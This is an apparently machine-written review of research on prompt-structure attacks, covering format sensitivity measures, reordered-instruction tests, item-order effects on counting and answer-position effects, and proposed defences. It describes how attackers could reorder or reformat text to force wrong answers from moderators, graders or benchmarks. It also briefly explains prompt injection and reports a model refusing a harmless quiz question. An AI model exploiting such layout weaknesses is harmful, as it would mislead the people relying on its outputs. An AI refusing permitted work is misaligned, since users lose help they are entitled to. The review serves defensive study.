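# Defences against prompt-structure attacks on language models: adversarial training, prompt filtering and consistency checks

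## Prompt-structure sensitivity and how it can be exploited

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Most prompts contain an instruction, some background material, a question and perhaps a few solved examples. The prompt's structure is the order of these pieces, their labels, and the line breaks or punctuation that separate them. Models often answer differently when only the structure changes, a weakness known as format dependence. In a prompt-structure attack, someone deliberately chooses a structure that makes the model fail on content it would otherwise handle.

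Researchers have proposed three defences for deployed systems. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs chosen or optimised to make it fail. Prompt filtering inspects each prompt before it reaches the model to decide whether to block or flag it. A consistency check gives the model equivalent versions of a prompt at run time and compares the answers.

Here is one short prompt in two arrangements:

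```
Passage: The ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 35 minutes.
Question: When does it arrive?
```

```
QUESTION - When does it arrive?
PASSAGE - The ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 35 minutes.
```

Both versions contain the same facts and ask for the same thing, so the answer to both is 10:15. The order of the two lines, the capitals and the mark after each label carry no information about the ferry. A model that gets the first version right and the second wrong can evidently do the sum, but details irrelevant to the sum can make it fail.

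Some rearrangements of a prompt change the task. Shuffling the steps of a recipe changes the recipe, and reordering a list can change the answer to "which of these comes first?" A fair test therefore needs versions of the prompt that pose the same task. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, kept the content the same in every format and varied only structure and syntax.

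### Measures of sensitivity

Experiments in this field run the same items through several templates and compare the model's scores. A template is a fixed pattern that turns a task's raw content into a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a data point and its label and returns a written instruction and an expected response.

Suppose three templates score 80%, 70% and 40% on the same questions. Their mean is 63.3%, and the spread, which is the best score minus the worst, is 40 points. An attacker who can choose the template can force the worst score, 40%. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) uses the standard deviation of the scores instead of the spread, which here is 20.8 points. A benchmark report that used only the first template would show only the 80% score. Adding a fourth template can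 widen the spread but never narrow it, so a measured spread is always a lower bound on the spread across all possible templates.

All of these figures are built from accuracy, and accuracy can hide a great deal. Take four multiple-choice questions and two templates:

| Question | Correct option | Answer with first template | Answer with second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | C |
| 2 | D | D | A |
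| 3 | A | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | C |

Each template gets two questions right. The spread is zero and the worst-template score equals the mean, yet the model never gives the same answer twice. The measure that registers this is answer consistency, the share of items on which the model gives the same answer under every template; here it is 0%. (Disagreement on every item is possible only when accuracy is 50% or lower for at least one template, since two templates that each get more than half right must share some correct answers.)

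Milder versions of this appear in real data. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve templates that varied the instruction's wording and layout. Google's Gemma-2 model averaged about 90% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Human annotators marked the model's answers to 50 of those questions under all twelve templates, and only 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The figure was 73% across samples from six benchmarks and 52% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. Overall accuracy barely changed between templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

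Even answer consistency misses something, because it records only which answer came out. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that a model can give the same answer to two prompts with very different degrees of confidence. Their index uses the probabilities. For a set of N equivalent prompts x₁ … x_N with responses y₁ … y_N, it is

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) · | log ( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

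where P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model produces response yⱼ when given prompt xᵢ, and Lⱼ is the length of that response in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. For each response, the formula asks how much its probability shifts when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. A perfectly insensitive model scores zero. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that is reliably wrong also counts as stable. The index needs access to the model's probabilities, which a user of a commercial service may not have.

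In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question and options. They then compare those contributions under templates that differ in details such as letter case and separators. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half even when the answer stayed the same. They also rated the sensitivity of 50 open models on a scale where 2 would mean that every important contribution had flipped sign. The least sensitive, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.268 and the most sensitive 1.752. Models with lower scores tended to answer more consistently, but the scores don't measure how often these internal shifts lead to a wrong answer under another template.

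### What scale and instruction tuning change

The best-known figure for this sensitivity comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024). The paper uses a grammar to generate plausible formats by varying separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering, without changing the words of the labels. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, from only ten randomly sampled formats per task. The gaps persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning (further training on written instructions paired with good responses).

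These are old models, and later studies disagree about how far the problem has shrunk. Chatterjee and colleagues found in 2024 that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning necessarily lowered their sensitivity index. Qin and colleagues tested many more models and found that both usually reduce sensitivity. Almost every instruction-tuned model was less sensitive than its base version, and sensitivity fell steadily with size within a family. Choi also found that sensitivity fell sharply with size across Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a single task then cut the remaining sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models but made no reliable difference at 8 billion. However, Choi's variants are paraphrases, so the results apply more to wording than to layout.

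*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides contrary evidence. The study tried 30 different characters for separating the solved examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, varied by 18.3 to 29.4 points in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B was no steadier than its 8-billion-parameter version, and its scores on a test of everyday reasoning varied more, by 40 points compared with 29.1. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 32.97% to 78.59%.

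The findings probably conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Qin and colleagues average over pairs of templates, while Su and colleagues report the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A model can become steadier on average and still do very badly on one or two arrangements. GPT-4o seems to be an example. Its mean score over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark, which produced the lowest score, was a far outlier. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work on paraphrased prompts, where even high-performing models degraded substantially on their worst prompts, and those prompts were hard to predict.

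Hua and colleagues raise a more basic objection about scoring. Many experiments compare the probabilities of the option labels or look for an exact string, so they count a correct reply in an unexpected form as an error. Scored that way, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each reply had the correct meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The objection applies directly to the 76-point result, because Sclar and colleagues ranked the valid options by probability and, as a check, matched the start of the output against the expected string.

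Scoring errors do not fully explain the problem. The 73% figure comes from Hua and colleagues' own human annotation, not string matching. The error also does not always run in the direction they describe. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning appeared to increase sensitivity when Qwen3-8B wrote its answer freely, but not when label probabilities were compared, even though more than 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. And if another program reads the model's output and requires a single letter, a correct answer in the wrong form is still a failure, and anyone who can cause it has broken the system.

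A current model's average score probably varies far less with prompt layout than LLaMA-2's did. There is much less evidence of a similar improvement in its worst-case score, which is the one that matters to an attacker.

### From accident to attack

Sclar and colleagues restricted their grammar to formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the study of ordinary variation in phrasing from red-teaming, in which testers hunt for inputs that break a model. An attacker deliberately searches for the poor templates that ordinary users find only by chance. With GPT-4o and the 30 separators, picking one at random would lose about 9 points on average against the best choice, while deliberately picking the worst would lose more than 45.

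FormatSpread, the algorithm that Sclar and colleagues built to estimate spread, keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy of each prompt format. It repeatedly draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the most extreme draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the result. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst, but an attacker needs only the search for the worst. The procedure requires no access to the model's weights, and for GPT-3.5 it covered 320 formats at an average cost of under 10 dollars per task. However, it needs questions with known answers and many calls to the model. A bad format found on one model may also be harmless on another, since Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models in which formats work well.

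*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that reordering the tokens in a template is more likely to change a model's behaviour than altering a few of them. Chatterjee and colleagues found that template changes had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended ones.

The worst-template score assumes that the attacker uses one template for every question, but an attacker who can choose a template for each question can do more damage. In the table above, such an attacker would use the second template for questions 1 and 2 and the first for questions 3 and 4, and the score would drop from 50% to zero. Sadrieh's measurements suggest that choosing per question is the more realistic picture of the weakness. A single template is rarely the best or the worst on every example, and the interaction between template and example accounts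 for 54% of the variability per example. In Hua and colleagues' annotated sample, 27% of the questions had at least one template that produced a right answer and one that produced a wrong one. An attacker who knew which templates produced wrong answers could make the model fail on all of those questions. This is much harder to find out for a question whose answer the attacker does not yet have, so the method is limited to cases where the attacker can test templates beforehand.

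Users can exploit this sensitivity because they control the whole of their own message. A user who wants a good answer has no reason to spoil it, but may have one when someone else is using the model, for example to moderate the user's posts, grade an essay or screen a claim for fraud. The user could then try several layouts of the same text and submit the one that passes. People who run evaluations can also exploit the sensitivity. Su and colleagues showed that they could put any of the models they compared at the top of the ranking by changing only the separator.

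Many systems fetch web pages or files and paste them into the prompt. Whoever writes such a document controls the order, headings and punctuation inside it, but not the text around it. A seller whose product page feeds a shopping assistant could keep every statement on the page true while putting an unwelcome fact in the place or layout where the model is least likely to use it.

Another program can have the most control over a prompt's structure. The software that assembles the prompt sets the template, a search component orders the passages, and where one model writes prompts for another, the first model does both. An outsider who took over such a component, or a supplier with an interest in the result, could use it to lower the quality of selected answers while the logged prompts still contained all the right content.

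These three positions rest on reasoning about how such systems work. The studies named so far show the weakness in experiments, and none reports an attack on a deployed system that used rearrangement alone. Su and colleagues likewise show that rankings can be rigged this way, but do not claim that anyone has done so.

### How it differs from prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are better-known attacks that also work through the prompt. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model should treat as data, such as a line in a web page telling the model to ignore its task and do something else. In a jailbreak, the attacker disguises or reframes a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks depend on what the text says, so a defender can at least hope to recognise the added or rewritten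 words. A pure prompt-structure attack adds no instruction and disguises nothing, and each of its prompts could have come from an honest user who lays out text differently. It usually produces a wrong answer, whereas injection and jailbreaks aim to make the model take an action or produce text that it should not.

The line between prompt structure and content is not always clear. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, appended a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to questions and required a one-token answer. The accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 59% to 46%. When they let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. A stray word is added content, even if it is meaningless, so this change falls outside prompt structure, whereas changing a separator falls within it. An attacker can combine the two methods.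 *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) treats sensitivity to layout and deliberately built prefixes as parts of one problem, which is most serious when someone constructs the variation on purpose. The distinction still matters a great deal for filtering, because a filter can search for the text of an injected command, while a reordered prompt may contain no new text.

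## Instructions in scrambled order, and the three defences proposed

A prompt with several instructions usually lists them in the order the model should carry them out. *RIFT* (Reordered Instruction Following Testbed; Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tests prompts that list them in a different order. Its questions come from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a language model rephrased them as ordinary questions with short answers. Each question ends with an arrow and the number of the question to answer next, which is always the next one on the page in a linear prompt and a different one in a jumping prompt.

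Here is a jumping prompt in the same layout, with five invented questions:

```
1. Which planet is closest to the Sun? → Now Answer Question Number 3
2. Who wrote the novel Emma? → Now Answer Question Number 4
3. What is the capital of Kenya? → Now Answer Question Number 5
4. Which metal has the symbol Fe? → You are done.
5. How many strings does a violin have? → Now Answer Question Number 2
```

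The arrows lead from question 1 to 3, 5, 2 and 4, so the correct reply is "Mercury, Nairobi, four, Jane Austen, iron". A single number k, the jump distance, fixes the whole path. In a prompt with n questions, the one to answer after question i is

next(i) = (i + k) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and a remainder of 0 stands for question n. Here n = 5 and k = 2. Question 3 leads to question 5 because 3 + 2 leaves a remainder of 0, and question 5 leads to question 2 because 5 + 2 leaves a remainder of 2. Question 4 would lead back to question 1, so the prompt tells the model to stop there. The path reaches every question only if n and k have no common factor. With six questions and a jump distance of 2, the arrows would run from 1 to 3 to 5 and back to 1, and the model would never reach the even numbers.

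The real prompts were much longer, with 10 to 300 questions and an average of 155. Jaffe and colleagues ran 10,000 linear and 10,000 jumping prompts on six open models, using the same questions for both kinds. They also gave each model every question separately, to measure how many it could answer correctly. For the long prompts, the model had to reply with one comma-separated list of answers, in the order it answered the questions. A second language model compared this list with the correct one. The researchers checked 100 items by hand and agreed with its verdict on 98.

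### Accuracy in the three conditions

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Qwen3 "Thinking" models and the gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Qwen3 "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Model | Single questions | Linear, mean | Linear, median | Jumping, mean | Jumping, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.26 | 17.75 | 0 | 4.94 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.83 | 55.14 | 76.34 | 13.9 | 2.94 |
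| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.07 | 34.35 | 24.23 | 8.29 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.71 | 27.21 | 14.11 | 1.76 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80.48 | 51.91 | 68.57 | 9.25 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 75.30 | 40.00 | 31.15 | 2.43 | 1.02 |

Every model lost between 72% and 94% of its linear score when the arrows jumped. The abstract gives the drop as "up to 72%", but that figure is the difference in percentage points between scores on single questions and on prompts with jumps, and much of it is not caused by the jumps. For gpt-oss-120b, putting the questions into one long list in ordinary order lowered the score by 30 points, and the jumps lowered it by another 41. For gpt-oss-20b, the long list lowered the score by 56 points and the jumps by only 13 more.

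On at least half of the linear prompts, gpt-oss-20b got nothing right, although it could answer 73% of the questions. The larger gpt-oss model scored 76% or more on half of the linear prompts, so its mean of 55% implies that it did very badly on many of the others. These models seem either to handle a long list of questions well or to fail completely, even when the questions come in order.

Both kinds of prompt became harder as they got longer. Accuracy on linear prompts fell substantially between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, and accuracy on jumping prompts was close to zero for most models by 3,000 to 5,000. These lengths are far below the context windows (the longest text a model can take in) that the developers advertise, which are 131,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 262,000 for the Qwen3 models.

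### How the models failed

For each wrong answer, the second language model also recorded whether the answer would have been right for another question in the same prompt. This was true of 33% to 60% of wrong answers, depending on the model being tested. In linear prompts, it usually happened because the model skipped a question or answered one twice, which shifted all its later answers by one place.

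In jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within roughly the first 20 questions. After that, models went back to questions they had already answered, read an arrow as pointing to its own question, or treated the task as finished and stopped. Some returned an empty or incoherent reply. In one run, gpt-oss-20b failed to recall Dizzy Gillespie's nickname, wrote "This is impossible. I think better to refuse", and output only "Unable to comply." The difficulty of the question seems to have contributed to that failure as much as the jumps did.

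Reasoning training improved scores on jumping prompts. The Thinking models scored four to five times as high as the Instruct models of the same size, and the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model beat the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model, even though the larger model could answer more of the questions. Jaffe and colleagues found that models without reasoning training mostly did not follow the jumps, while reasoning models tended to follow them for a while and then loop or stop early.

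The instructions at the top of each prompt complicate this comparison. They included "Never analyze the task or comment on it" and required the model to stick with its first answer. An Instruct model that obeyed could not write down which question it had reached, whereas a Thinking model could keep notes in its reasoning. The gap may therefore come partly from the ability to keep notes, and not only from what the models learned in training.

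### What the drop measures

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to structure is a fundamental limitation of current models. Because the questions are the same in both kinds of prompt, they attribute the difference in scores to the loss of continuity. However, a jumping prompt also requires the model to read a number at each step, find the question with that number among several thousand tokens, and keep its place. In a linear prompt, the next question follows directly. A model that fails may never have been able to follow 155 pointers in a row, which is a different weakness from losing an ability when the layout changes.

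The correct reply also differs. For the five questions above, the linear list begins "Mercury, Jane Austen" and the jumping list begins "Mercury, Nairobi". The two prompts therefore pose different tasks, so the drop between them doesn't measure format dependence alone.

A better match for each jumping prompt would be a linear prompt that calls for the same list. A program could build one by following the arrows, printing the questions in the order the model should answer them, and renumbering them. The same program would work as a defence, because it would turn every jumping prompt into a linear one, on which gpt-oss-120b scores about 55%. If the program sent the questions one at a time, the model would score about 85%. This defence needs no retraining, but it works only because RIFT's arrows always have the same form.

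The scoring probably exaggerates the failures as well. Suppose a model skips question 3 in the example and replies "Mercury, four, Jane Austen, iron". All four answers are right, but only Mercury is in the right place, so the score is 20%. In a list of 155 answers, a single skip at the tenth place would leave nine correct, or 6%. An extra comma could have the same effect. The researchers removed questions whose correct answer contained a comma, but a model that wrote "Nairobi, Kenya" could still shift every later answer by one place. Asking for the question number beside each answer would have shown which low scores came from one slip. The 33% to 60% of wrong answers that belonged to other questions include such cases, but that figure doesn't distinguish them from answers given by a model that had lost track of the order entirely.

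The lowest scores may come from models that did not follow the jumps at all. A model that ignored the arrows in the example and answered questions 1 to 5 in order would match the correct list only in the first position. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's median of 0.66% is about one correct answer in 150, which is roughly what a model would score by answering the questions in the order they are printed.

The low average scores are compatible with some ability to follow short paths, because the prompts are long on average. A model that correctly answered only the first 20 questions of a 155-question prompt would score 13%, close to gpt-oss-120b's mean. An operator whose tasks have five or ten steps should therefore not expect failures on this scale.

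Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an honours thesis at Emory University, tried to repair the failures by changing the prompt. He compared the original prompt with three more structured ones, called plan-first, explicit-path and generate-path. These raised coverage, the share of required steps that the model attempted, from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. Stopping too soon is therefore only part of most models' trouble with long jumping prompts, since they still get most answers wrong when they carry on to the end.

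Reicin also found that models did about 17% better with a path they had generated themselves than with one that an algorithm supplied in the same format. Supplying a correct path did not remove the difficulty, so keeping to a path seems to be hard even when it is written out. But changing the prompt multiplied accuracy by about ten, so it would be too strong to claim that the models cannot do the task. RIFT is good evidence that models are unreliable at long, out-of-order procedures, but much weaker evidence that rearranging a prompt makes a model fail at something it can otherwise do.

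### Order effects without pointers

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*. They gave a model 2,000 short items, such as film-review sentences, and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. One label always applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. The correct answer is a single label that does not depend on the order of the items, so the model has no pointers to follow or list to misalign.

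Four other versions of the task used arithmetic problems, names of people and places, counts of the word "the", and the two meanings of "java". The researchers kept only items that two of the models labelled correctly when given them one at a time. Mistakes on single items should therefore almost never change the result. Even a model with only a 90% chance of labelling each item correctly would have about a one in a billion chance of getting the majority wrong.

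Chen and colleagues arranged each set in seven ways. One was random, and the others placed the majority items at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or in some mixture of these. They tested 15 models, including several from 2026. The table shows six of the models, with their accuracy over all the arrangements (guessing would score 50%), the gap between the best and worst arrangement, and the share of runs that produced no usable answer.

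| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | No usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 43.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 |

No model had a gap below 40 points. Most did best when the majority items came first, and over half did worst when those items were in the middle. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 90 points means that it scored at least 90% with its best arrangement and at most 10% with its worst. A model that scores far below 50% does worse than random guessing, because it reliably names the minority label as the majority. Someone who could control the order of a set of reviews could therefore reverse the model's verdict without changing their text.

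The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Each arrangement had only ten runs per selection of items, and the researchers picked the best and worst of the seven arrangements after seeing the results, which tends to widen the gap. They also left out runs without a usable answer, which made up 89% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs and 95% of MiniMax M2.7's. But chance would not produce an advantage for the same end of the list in model after model, and the effect still appeared with only 100 items.

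The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. Chen and colleagues read all 222 reasoning traces from four reasoning models that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of these traces, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list, and it typically stopped within the first 200. In 201 of its 211 valid runs, gpt-oss-120b mentioned fewer than a quarter of the item numbers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mentioned all 2,000 item numbers in 18 runs and answered correctly in each of them. A trace does not record everything a model computes, so a model may use items it never mentions.

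The experiment's limit of 20,000 tokens per reply may have encouraged this shortcut, since it left only ten tokens for each item. Raising the limit to 100,000 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B greatly reduced the number of unusable answers, but the model remained sensitive to order. Three alternative prompts did not reliably help. One stressed that every item mattered, another suggested counting in groups, and the third had the model write its own instructions first.

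The errors here are therefore also partly due to missing ability, because the models apparently either cannot or do not count 2,000 items. Unlike in RIFT, the order of the items determines whether the shortcut gives the right answer, so anyone who controls the order can control whether the model makes an error.

### Where the three defences come from

Neither paper proposes adversarial training, prompt filtering and consistency checks as measures for deployed systems. RIFT's limitations section covers computing power, the use of a language model as a grader, the single type of task and the small range of structures. In their conclusion, Jaffe and colleagues call for changes to the models themselves: explicit tracking of how far a model has got, attention (the mechanism by which a model relates one part of a text to another) that follows a graph, and training objectives that emphasise robustness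 to structure. The training proposal has a similar aim to adversarial training, but they do not mention choosing prompts to make the model fail.

Chen and colleagues also suggest specialised training, but most of their ideas concern how to divide the work. A model could label each review separately, and ordinary code could then count the labels. Because each prompt would contain only one review, an attacker would gain nothing by reordering the reviews. This would take 2,000 short calls to the model instead of one long one.

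Other papers on prompt structure offer different remedies. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) studied prompts that place the background passage after the question. They tested several run-time fixes, such as repeating the answer options at the end, and listed the lack of a practical training-time fix as a limitation of their work. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) deals more directly with security, examining how prompt structure affects the measured success rate of attacks. Its ethics statement warns that models may be fragile to different structures, but the safeguard it describes is releasing the research tools and data only to people with a legitimate need for them.

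Research on prompt injection includes combinations much closer to the three defences. *TRACER* (2026) presents a training method against commands hidden in documents and tool outputs. Its ethics section recommends combining robust training with filters on retrieved text, validation of tool outputs, monitoring and restricted access to tools. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defends against injected text and hidden triggers by combining robust training, layered filters and committees of different models that vote on an answer.

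The three defences thus look like general security practice applied to a new problem, and their success against injected commands is poor evidence that they work against rearrangement. If an injected command works on only one model in a committee of seven, the other six can outvote it. But most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested favoured the beginning of the list, so the members of such a committee could all give the same wrong answer. A check has to change the order of the prompt as well as the model to expose an order effect.

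### What each defence would need

The table sets out what an operator would need in order to use each defence against rearranged prompts.

| Requirement | Adversarial training | Prompt filtering | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of changes that preserve meaning | Usually, to generate the training prompts | Not if it only looks for known bad layouts | Yes, to generate the other versions |
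| A way to know that two prompts are equivalent | Yes, or the model learns to ignore differences that matter | Only if it compares the prompt with a standard version | Yes, and a way to know that two answers are equivalent |
| Access to the model's weights | Yes | No | No |
| Extra model calls | Many in training, none at run time | None for simple rules, one or more if the filter is itself a model | At least one for every prompt |
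| A rule for when the check fails | Not applicable, as nothing at run time signals a failure | Block, flag or let through | Choose an answer, withhold it or ask a person |

Equivalence is easy to establish for a set of reviews, because their order doesn't affect the answer to the question. It is harder for RIFT's prompts. A check that compared the replies to a jumping prompt and a linear one would report a failure even if both replies were correct, because the correct lists differ. It would first have to match each answer to its question by following the arrows. A program that can do that can also put the questions in order before passing them to the model, which makes the check unnecessary.

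A filter could easily detect RIFT's arrows, but a rule against arrows would also block the linear prompts that contain them. Detecting that someone had sorted the reviews by verdict would be harder, because the filter would have to identify the negative ones, which is most of the task it is supposed to protect.

Only those who can change a model can use adversarial training. A company that uses a commercial model through an interface usually has to rely on the developer to do the training, or on whatever fine-tuning the developer allows. The developer has to guess which rearrangements attackers will try. Neither RIFT nor the study of item order tested whether a model trained on one kind of reordering would also perform well on another.

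For the reviews, a consistency check would shuffle the list and would need another full-length call for each order. Even one shuffle stops the attacker from choosing the order. An idealised model that classifies the first 200 of the 2,000 reviews perfectly and ignores the rest will always get the majority wrong if an attacker puts the minority first. In a random order, it gets the majority right about 92% of the time, because the first 200 reviews are then a random sample.

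Shuffling makes the shortcut work more often, but the model still ignores nine-tenths of the reviews. An operator who saw the improved results might think the problem was solved. If the reviews were split 51% to 49% instead of 55% to 45%, the same model would be right in only about 59% of random orders.

Disagreement between the versions is at least a warning, and the operator must then decide how to respond. Returning the most common answer keeps the service running but can repeat an error that most of the orders share. Withholding the answer avoids that risk, but an attacker who found an arrangement that reliably caused disagreement could then stop the system from answering.

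## Evidence placed after the question

A reading-comprehension prompt is much simpler than a long list of instructions or reviews. It contains one passage, one question and, in a multiple-choice test, a few options. Ok and Lee found that the order of these parts alone changed accuracy by almost 15 points on average.

They compared two orders. In CQO, the context (the passage) comes before the question and the options. In QOC, the question and options come first and the passage last. Here is the ferry passage in both orders, in the layout they used but with invented options:

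```
Context: The ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 35 minutes.
Question: When does it arrive?
Options:
A : 9:40
B : 10:15
C : 10:35
D : 11:00
Among A to D, the answer is:
```

```
Question: When does it arrive?
Options:
A : 9:40
B : 10:15
C : 10:35
D : 11:00
Context: The ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 35 minutes.
Among A to D, the answer is:
```

The correct reply is "B" in both cases. The task is exactly the same in both orders, unlike in RIFT's linear and jumping prompts, so any difference in accuracy is due to the format.

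Ok and Lee tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. LogiQA contains logic problems from the Chinese civil service examination, and SciQ contains science questions with short supporting passages. RACE-M and RACE-H come from English examinations for Chinese middle and high schools. The table gives mean accuracy over the 21 models, in per cent.

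| Dataset | CQO | QOC | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.08 | 32.94 | 6.14 |
| SciQ | 94.16 | 86.89 | 7.27 |
| RACE-M | 74.32 | 49.57 | 24.75 |
| RACE-H | 69.48 | 48.76 | 20.72 |
| Mean | 69.26 | 54.54 | 14.72 |

Every model averaged 10.0 to 18.6 points higher with the passage first. Qwen2.5-7B's score on RACE-M fell from 90.6% to 62.8% when the passage moved to the end.

Ok and Lee attribute the larger differences on RACE to its longer passages, but RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M and a smaller difference. How much the models need the passage to answer may matter more than its length. On SciQ, they seem to know most of the answers without it, and on LogiQA they do so poorly in either order that their accuracy has little room to fall.

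### Why the options cannot take in a later passage

The 21 models are decoder-only, the type behind most chatbots. They represent each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and update these states in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token's state draw on the states of other tokens. Causal attention limits this to the token itself and the tokens before it.

In the QOC version of the ferry prompt, the passage comes after the options. In the first layer, the state for option B, "10:15", can therefore draw only on the question, option A and itself. In each later layer, it can draw on the updated states of those same tokens, but none of them has taken in the passage either. When the model processes "the crossing takes 35 minutes", it cannot revise the state of option B. The closing line, which asks for the answer, can draw on both the options and the passage.

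Ok and Lee put this formally. If x₁ … x_t are the tokens up to position t, the final hidden state at that position is

h_t = f(x₁, …, x_t)

In QOC, the states of the options therefore depend only on the question Q and the options O, so h_O = f(Q, O). It follows that

I(h_O ; C | Q, O) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it measures how much the option states reveal about the passage C to someone who already knows the question and options. The answer is nothing, because any other passage would leave those states exactly as they are. In CQO, h_O = f(C, Q, O), so the option states can contain information from the passage.

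In QOC the passage tokens come after the options, so their states can draw on the options. While processing "35 minutes", a model could in principle already work out that the evidence favours 10:15, then use that result at the closing line. Ok and Lee's inference that the model must compare the passage with the options in a single final step therefore goes further than the formula.

CQO has a blind spot too. Its passage states contain no information about the question, because the question comes later:

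I(h_C ; Q, O | C) = 0

With causal attention, the model therefore processes whichever part of the prompt comes first without access to the other part. The attention formula alone doesn't determine which order produces better answers, because that also depends on how the model has learned to use each part.

### Familiarity and forgetting

One rival explanation is that models have seen far more text with the passage first. Ok and Lee compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found almost the same average difference between the orders, 14.70 points for the base models and 14.12 for the tuned ones. Adding five solved examples in QOC order to the prompt raised QOC accuracy only from 54.5% to 57.6%.

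They take these results to rule out familiarity, but the evidence is not strong enough. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of text, in which passages may usually come before questions about them. Comparing it with its tuned version tests only the last stage of training. Solved examples also helped some models a great deal without changing their weights. Qwen3-0.6B gained 11 points from five examples.

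The evidence against forgetting is more convincing. A model might lose track of the options while processing a long passage, so the researchers asked the models to repeat each option word for word. The models succeeded 94.7% of the time in QOC and 93.5% in CQO. They still had access to the options but did not match them well with the evidence.

Removing the passage from QOC prompts left average accuracy almost unchanged, although the passage evidently had some influence on the answers. Ok and Lee used the model's gradients to estimate how strongly each token influenced the answer, and the passage accounted for 80% of the total influence in CQO and 34% in QOC.

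### Models that can look ahead

If causal attention is responsible, models without it should give similar answers in both orders. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Ok and Lee reported for several model designs.

| Model | Can earlier tokens draw on later ones? | CQO | QOC | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only models | No | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba-7B, base | No | 72.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 |
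| FalconMamba-7B, instruct | No | 74.0 | 55.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (LogiQA only) | No | 66.8 | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Flan-T5, mean of four sizes | Yes, within the prompt | 68.0 | 65.7 | 2.3 |
| Six encoder-only models | Yes | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B, base | Yes, within a block | 77.6 | 78.0 | −0.4 |
| Dream-7B, instruct | Yes, within a block | 79.6 | 78.1 | 1.5 |

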